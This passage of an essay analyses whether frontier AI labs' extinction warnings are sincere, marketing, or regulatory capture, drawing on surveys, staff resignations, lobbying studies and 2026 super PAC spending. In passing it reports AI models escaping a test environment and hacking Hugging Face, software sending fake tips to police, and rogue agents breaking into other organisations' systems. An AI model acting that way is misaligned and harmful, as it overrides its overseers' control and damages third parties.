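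These results support the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but they show less clearly how dangerous it was. The simulated networks had no security monitoring and nobody defending them, so the April tests could not show how the model would do against a well-protected company. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos and several other models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, scored above 85 percent on easier, isolated tasks. Mythos's advantage was in carrying out long sequences of steps. None of the tests addressed whether Anthropic needed to keep the model from the public.

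So Bender's word "unsubstantiated" does not fit Mythos, but Altman's word "marketing" still might, because a true warning can also sell the product. A bank looking for security flaws in its own software needs the same skill as a criminal trying to break in. An honest warning about Mythos was therefore close to a description of what it could do for a paying customer, and the government's test results were a better endorsement than anything Anthropic could have written. Withholding the model probably helped too, since a company that gives up sales makes its warning more believable and therefore better advertising.

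This reasoning is much weaker for warnings of extinction. A business has no good use for the ability to wipe out humanity, so a customer has to infer more to get from "this might kill us all" to "this would help my business".

We cannot tell from the Mythos episode whether Anthropic meant to advertise. The dangers a lab chooses to publicise would be better evidence. Hacking and escaping human control make a model look powerful, while inventing facts and copying other people's work make it look shoddy. A lab that talked only about the impressive dangers would look more like an advertiser. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of AI agents going rogue bring the companies press coverage and impress investors. That may be true of some of these stories, but one such story in 2026, that Anthropic's software had sent fake tips to the Philadelphia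 police, was poor advertising.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics who worry about distraction say that biased decisions, lost or badly paid work, the use of copyrighted books and art, and invasions of privacy are being neglected. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds data centers and AI weapons. These critics argue that public attention and lawmakers' time are limited, so a company accused of copying novels would prefer that Congress discuss whether AI could end the world.

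Fear of catastrophe could also shape the content of a law. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) cites the draft AI safety bill that Anthropic was pitching to federal lawmakers in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. None of the rogue-agent incidents that the labs disclosed in the summer of 2026 seems to have come near that level, although some involved breaking into other organisations' systems. Merchant thinks the bill would use up the political will for stronger rules. He goes too far in claiming that it would explicitly permit AI models to risk killing dozens of people, because the threshold limits when the government may block a model, not which acts are lawful. Still, a law written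 with extinction in mind can easily leave out smaller harms.

Speculative fears also misdirected lawmakers in Europe at first, although the exaggerated danger there was not extinction. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, early drafts of the EU's AI Act treated emotion-reading software mainly as a tool of mass manipulation, a worry the paper considers fanciful. Campaigners who knew the subject then persuaded legislators to turn to the harms that such software actually causes.

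The distraction argument depends on showing that talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment, and that these effects keep people from dealing with current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both claims. It argues that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and may also have caused the worry about extinction, and that investment in AI does not by itself stop anyone from regulating bias. It allows that extinction talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down present harms.

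### The survey experiments

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. One of four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the groups' reactions.

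Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right, reading about extinction should have made people less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some would appear to be supported by chance. "Clear" marks a result that remained statistically significant after they corrected for this.

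| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |

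The headlines raised people's worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce worry about anything else, and in February they slightly raised worry about immediate harms too. The only result that favoured the critics came in May, when readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, all four groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

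This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant read only five short items. The experiments also took place in 2024, before the wave of extinction warnings in September 2026. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through a website for paid survey-takers and balanced them by sex and ideology, so the samples may differ from the public in other ways.

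A more serious limit is that the experiments measured concern, which isn't scarce in the way lawmakers' time is. A participant can give a high rating to both extinction and bias, but a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI loses that time for copyright. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To test that, researchers would need to count hearings, staff and bills, and find out whether work on present harms fell as talk of extinction rose.

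Britain's House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Such fears may even help the critics. Merchant does not believe that AI will exterminate anyone, but he wrote in September 2026 that the idea might fuel the movement against the companies building it.

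## The case that the labs believe their warnings

Some leaders of the frontier labs warned about AI before they had anything to sell. Scientists with no shares in a lab often agree with them, and a few employees have given up money to repeat the warning.

### Before there was a product

In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind and before the company had a product, Shane Legg told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman opened a post on his personal blog by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A late 2024 essay on executives' motives in The Obsolete Newsletter quoted that post and argued that what the founders said a decade earlier was probably close to what they thought.

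Amodei's early record is more technical. In 2016, while at Google, he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about how AI systems could cause harm by accident. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or switch off its own camera so it sees no mess. Because the paper deliberately kept to practical problems, it is good evidence that Amodei worried early about AI pursuing the wrong goals, but not that he expected AI to kill anyone. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that one of his co-authors, Paul Christiano, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

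Private messages are usually better evidence than public ones, because people don't write them to impress customers or lawmakers. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some private messages public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. But the message was also a pitch to a possible funder. Musk was already well known for fearing AI, and he became one of OpenAI's main early donors.

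Altman could gain from fear even without a product, because OpenAI began as a non-profit that sought money and recruits by arguing that AI was dangerous. One reader of the 2024 essay commented that Altman had behaved like someone who hyped the risk of extinction to win support, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. The journalist guessed that Altman did believe what he wrote in 2015, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the danger familiar the year before.

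The same essay notes that most heads of big technology companies don't talk this way. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one chief executive expected fear of AI to hurt his company. This is strong evidence against a plot by the whole industry, but weaker evidence against Sacks and Ng's charge that fear helps a few leading labs at the expense of companies like Meta.

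### Scientists with no shares in a lab

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who stayed in academia, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate beside those of Hinton (10 to 20 percent), Amodei (10 to 25 percent) and LeCun (less than 0.01 percent). Amodei's figure is close to Bengio's and Hinton's, and neither of them has an AI company to promote, so Amodei could have reached it without a financial motive.

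Surveys give some idea of how common such views are. The best known, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those invited. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some people gave very large numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that, on another question, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

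The low response rate is a weakness, because worried researchers may be more likely to complete a survey about the future of AI. If nobody who ignored the invitation shared the worry, the 38 percent would fall to about 6 percent of everyone invited. The true share is probably well above that, but self-selection can have a large effect. When researchers put almost the same extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also acknowledges that answers shift with apparently unimportant changes in how a question is worded.

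A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers found them far less fixated on extinction than the headlines suggest (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). The two surveys don't contradict each other, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about something nearer. In a survey reported in November 2026, over half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), though people can want that for many reasons besides extinction.

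Many people outside the labs believe the labs' warnings about AI, so it would be normal for a lab's chief executive to believe them too. Surveys can't show whether a particular executive does.

### Employees who left, and some who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and denied that the fear inside them was a "marketing stunt" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). In his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the labs understate their fear in public, whereas most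 critics allege that they exaggerate it.

Coxon gave up money to say this. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI as well. Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

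David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He may have given up little beyond his job, since he had been there for three and a half years, so his testimony matters more for what he had seen than for what he sacrificed. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 product launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. He wanted labs to adopt layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices" but that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)). He did not accuse them of pretending. OpenAI replied that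 it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Some people who kept their jobs were just as blunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The writer Cal Newport, who quotes the reply, found it shocking. A company might boast that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, but it is hard to see why Anthropic would have wanted a senior employee to say that it doesn't know how to control the product, especially while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. At Google DeepMind, the researcher Neel Nanda also put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing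 self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

All this is strong evidence that people inside the labs believe the warnings. It is weaker evidence that the executives who decide what to ask of Congress believe them, and it reflects badly on those executives. Coxon and Robinson left because they thought their employers were not acting as people who believed the warnings should.

### Amodei's reply of August 2026

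Amodei responded to two charges in a post on X on 15 August 2026: that Anthropic's proposals protect it from competition, and that his warnings have turned the public against AI. He argued against the first by saying that fair institutions can spread power rather than concentrate it. Courts may seem stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does.

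To show that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller companies, he pointed to their exemption in SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, according to Amodei's statement of October 2025. SB 1047, an earlier California bill on which Anthropic was ambivalent, also exempted smaller developers, but Anthropic objected that the exemption's threshold was too low. A later section examines whether such exemptions work. Anthropic also favours federal testing that would be more rigorous for the most advanced models. Its preferred form of pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, would restrain the best models but not companies that are catching up.

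Amodei has been less consistent about how pacing would affect the leading labs' business. In the August post he wrote that it "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs" and helps their challengers. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true if the leading labs slow down together and keep their positions relative to each other, while smaller companies catch up a little. But the labs would then seem to sacrifice less than the August post suggested.

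On the second charge, Amodei traced the "crisis of trust" to a decades-old suspicion that companies, governments and the technology industry are always looking for new ways to cheat the public. He thought curing cancer would help, but advertisements promising that AI will cure it would not. This explanation conveniently clears him of blame, though that doesn't make it wrong. He also argued that honesty about the risks is right in itself and, for public trust, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" avoiding the subject (Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*), so even he does not present his warnings as a pure sacrifice.

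### Beliefs that pay

People can sincerely come to hold opinions that benefit them. Someone whose wealth, friendships and daily work depend on a belief will constantly hear arguments for it and have little reason to test it. Labs also end up with few staff who think nobody should build advanced AI, because such people either don't apply or leave, as Coxon did. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic until February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)).

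The leaders' public statements have changed as their companies have grown. By November 2023 Altman was saying he did not think we would all go extinct. In an essay the following September, the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. Ma notes that Altman and Amodei later softened their warnings about jobs too, as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The Obsolete Newsletter blames pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the executives may have changed their minds as they saw how AI was developing.

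These changes count against the labs because they suggest that executives adjust their message to suit the business. But the executives became more reassuring, which also weakens the critics' case. If they had thought fear was good for business, they would have had no reason to play it down. Amodei has since become more alarmed about losing control of AI, and he called for slower progress just as Anthropic was preparing its share sale.

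The belief that AI is dangerous benefits a lab most when the lab also believes it should build AI before someone worse does. Together, these beliefs justify raising billions, hiring the best researchers and training the largest model, which an ambitious company would want to do anyway. Altman expressed this view in a 2015 message to Musk, with Google as the worse developer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more responsible one. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

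A lab that believes its warnings can still make unfair proposals. Sincerity might even make unfair proposals more likely, since executives who are convinced they are preventing a catastrophe may be slow to notice that their proposals also benefit their company.

### Why they keep building

Many people doubt the labs' sincerity because the labs keep building what they say might kill everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei answers that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore seeks a "middle way", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes its rivals compete on safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the labs' position as a trap in which everyone involved appears to believe in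 the risk but nobody thinks that stopping alone would help.

A lab's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still build it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if they quit and leave the field to careless rivals, and at 18 percent if they stay and set an example. They should stay, even though they think the risk is appalling. But if their presence makes everyone else hurry and raises the chance to 22 percent, they should quit. The decision depends on how careful they are compared with their rivals and how much they speed up the race, and they have every reason to judge both in their own favor.

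The labs' decision to keep building is weak evidence of what they believe, because a lab that cared only about money would keep building too. Their voluntary sacrifices are better evidence. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then dissolved the team in May 2024. It disbanded the successor team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. On the other hand, after its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August, Kahn reports. That was a real sacrifice, though a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same after such a public embarrassment.

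Amodei used to think that slowing down made little sense. He writes that doing so with the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for its rivals. This exposes the company to unwelcome findings, but is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. Amodei's plan for limiting the pace of progress itself relies on agreement with other companies and help from governments.

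## The case that the labs mostly work to weaken regulation

A company can sincerely fear AI and still not want a government telling it how to build AI. Many people who study corporate influence think the labs and the larger technology companies use their influence mostly to avoid, delay or weaken rules. If so, Sacks and Andreessen are wrong about which way the companies push regulation, and fear of AI is an obstacle for the leading companies.

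AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* accuses the industry of welcoming oversight only when it is light. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with a US government institute on testing their models. But large parts of the technology industry fought "with all their might" against SB 1047, a California bill that proposed documentation and review requirements for the largest developers. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* had earlier blamed lobbying by big technology companies for delaying regulation, and counted thirty lobbyists at Meta.

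### What policy experts feared

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues reported 17 interviews from early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said developers had no reason yet to seek protection because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That is no longer true, at least for Anthropic. The other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. This is still a fair point about start-ups that want to train the largest models, but not about companies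 that build cheaper ones.

The paper lists 15 ways industry can influence policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering what lawmakers think the problem is, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies do this when they argue that regulation would make America lose the race with China, or when they offer their own safety policies as a model for the law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. Two interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

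Even so, most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn that alleging capture can be premature while the debate over the rules continues.

Their paper also cites lobbying figures. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered that year were with industry. These figures show who has access to policymakers, but American lobbying disclosures do not require a company to say which side of a bill it took, so labs on opposite sides of a strict law can file almost identical forms.

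### What companies said in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 at random from a collection their own experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article and marked any of 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research. They found 249 instances.

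In 49 of the articles, the coders also found justifications from companies and officials. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of all articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15 percent) and appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in "the AI race".

None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI is dangerous, although one of the four events was Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. The coders described the arguments in their own words rather than choosing from a list, so they could have recorded warnings of catastrophe. But they were looking for arguments that excuse capture, and might not have counted a safety warning as one. The sample also ends in March 2025, before Sacks attacked Anthropic and before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

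The results do include one kind of fear, because appeals to the national interest often rest on fear of losing to another country. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which policymakers who fear that China or the United States will dominate AI remove any safeguard that might slow their own side down. Abiri argues that national security needs stronger rules instead.

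The study cannot show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. The results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35.

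This study also uses "capture" broadly. Its ten most common mechanisms include ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in self-serving ways, and some of those cases concerned copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm, but that does not mean it has changed what a regulator does. By Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, many of the 249 instances are attempts at influence or lawbreaking rather than capture.

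### What companies told regulators

When a US agency considers a new rule, it usually has to invite written comments and take them into account. Large companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested part of this idea using 2,664 comments on 40 potential AI regulations and requests for information.

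Businesses supplied less evidence than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the detailed argument to them.

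Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture. That fits the 2024 interviews, in which only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information. But the study's "business" category includes every kind of company, and only a handful are frontier labs. A count of citations also doesn't show whom the officials believed, and a company with easy access to a minister or senator may have influence that the count misses.

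### Safety research as a reason to wait

The labs' safety work can become an argument against binding rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how file-sharing services dealt with copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, where a company designs its technology so that a law is hard to apply, from change, where it tries to alter the law.

Encryption can help a company avoid regulation, because a messaging company that cannot read its users' messages cannot hand them over to a regulator. Synthetic data can also help, because privacy laws may not cover artificial records that describe no real person. Yew and Judge don't deny that both techniques may also protect people, but they argue that lawmakers who see only the protection will miss the legal advantage to the company.

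Their main example of change is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. A lab publishes a voluntary policy promising to add certain safeguards if a test finds a certain level of danger. It describes the tests as scientific, which makes the promise credible. When lawmakers propose a binding rule, the lab replies that the science of testing is still too immature. Companies then help pay for more research, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable while the law is delayed. In 2023 OpenAI called methods for evaluating AI risk "nascent" and urged the government to help develop them. A year later Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

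The lab's two claims are consistent, because a test can be good enough for a company to act on and still too unreliable to decide whether the company has broken the law. The argument also doesn't show that anyone was insincere. We can tell whether a concern about immature science is real or an excuse by seeing whether the company accepts binding rules once the science improves. By July 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing, which suggests his concern was real, although SB 1047 had been dead for nearly two years by then.

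Yew and Judge identify a way for a lab to benefit from fear of AI that the shut-out argument misses. When people are worried about AI, a lab's voluntary safety policy can reassure lawmakers enough that they leave safety to the company. The policy would earn the lab little credit if nobody were worried.

Another of their examples counts against the shut-out argument. Google told the EU that the AI Act should not cover open-source software, and the final law exempts open-source systems from many of its requirements. So at least one owner of a frontier lab lobbied to protect the competition that Ng and Gurley say the leading companies want to suppress.

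### The super PACs

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel of influence in only four of the 2024 interviews, though another expert expected them to become one. They had become one by the 2026 midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates.

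Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a second aim, to punish lawmakers who push state rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

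A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. That is less than six hours of Anthropic's revenue at the August 2026 rate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections, so the gift should not appear in the campaign totals. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network.

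Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more of it. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, which counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage's figures count against the view that the industry buys influence mainly to weaken rules, since most of the money came from groups that want more regulation. But not all of that money came from AI companies or their staff. Guardrails Alliance, for example, is also funded by teachers' unions.

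Leading the Future's accounts are hard to follow because it routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Leading the Future wanted to punish him and spent over $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

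The table shows how the two networks did in the November races that Gage singles out. It leaves out Leading the Future's many safe seats.

| Race | Candidate and backer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Montana 1st district | Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Leading the Future) | Lost |
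| Florida 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future) against Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th, Pennsylvania 7th and California 11th districts | Four Democrats (Public First) | All won |
| Texas 9th, Texas 35th and Alabama 2nd districts | Three Republicans (Public First) | All lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican (Public First) | Won |

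Leading the Future spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive race. Press reports put the total at $4.8 million, though the filings Gage used show $3.2 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline".

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) conclude in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional races.

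A super PAC's win rate is a poor guide to its power, because the PAC can back candidates who are likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats, and only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge.

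Money spent on a safe seat may still make the winner grateful. A large political fund can also frighten politicians it never targets. If it does, they may not introduce bills they otherwise would have, which is hard to observe. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates open to taking AI risks seriously, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he stepped in because he feared politicians would feel they "can't say anything". Leading the Future's defeats in November probably made it less frightening, but it still had over $20 million in the bank.

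### When opposition is not capture

Opposing a bad bill is not regulatory capture. A company may know that a proposed test doesn't work, or that a definition would cover software nobody meant to regulate, and lawmakers benefit from hearing this. It may also want one national law because complying with fifty different ones is expensive, which is a legitimate reason even if the company would prefer a weak law. Critics who say the labs have captured regulation by weakening it must also show what the public lost. The super PAC figures are evidence only of an attempt to influence Congress, and that attempt was not very successful in November 2026.

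The labs also don't appear to share a single interest. Anthropic has funded the campaign opposing Leading the Future, which Brockman helped to fund. The start-ups that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in would gain from light rules whether or not the frontier labs did. OpenAI itself is divided. Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, and that at least one OpenAI researcher was among the donors supporting candidates who favour regulation.

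Anthropic's gift is good evidence that it does not simply want as little regulation as possible. But the gift is not evidence against Sacks's view, since he would expect a company trying to burden its rivals to pay for this kind of campaign.

Both accusations can be true of the same law. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would be too weak to restrain the leading companies but would still hurt smaller ones.

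## What the labs have asked lawmakers for, 2023 to 2026

The labs' positions on bills are a good test of their motives, because different motives would likely lead them to take different positions. If they want to shut out competitors, they would push for strict rules, resist exemptions for small developers and try to have open-weight models covered. If they believe their own warnings, they would support rules that restrain themselves, including rules that other large companies oppose. If they mainly want to weaken regulation, they would welcome it in public and then ask for amendments that remove the enforceable parts.

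These predictions partly overlap, since a lab can have legitimate reasons to oppose a bill or to want a single national law. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a study of how Congress has overridden state law, finds that federal regulation is most likely when an industry is "more afraid of multiplying state requirements than any single federal rule". So a lab could ask for federal rules without fearing either AI or its rivals. The best evidence is what a company does about a bill that might pass, since a chief executive's essay commits the company to very little.

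### OpenAI's licensing proposal and its retreat

In his May 2023 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a certain capability level. In his spoken testimony he went further, saying he would create an agency that could also take licences away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. This proposal fits the shut-out account better than anything else OpenAI has asked for. It would have spared start-ups with weaker models, but anyone trying to catch up with OpenAI would have needed permission even to build a comparable model.

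A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed documents showing that the company had worked to soften the EU's AI Act. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI argued successfully that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high risk", a category with strict legal requirements. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022. That was two months before ChatGPT's release and eight months before Altman's testimony, so the documents don't show that he opposed licences in Brussels at the same time as he requested them in Washington. The change was defensible, because the same model can screen job applicants or write birthday poems, and only the first use is obviously risky. But it would have left more of the legal burden on OpenAI's customers. The final Act gave general-purpose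 models separate duties.

By May 2025 Altman opposed his own earlier idea. He told another Senate committee that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Policy Press's account of the hearing. When a senator asked about the milder option of having a federal standards agency set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

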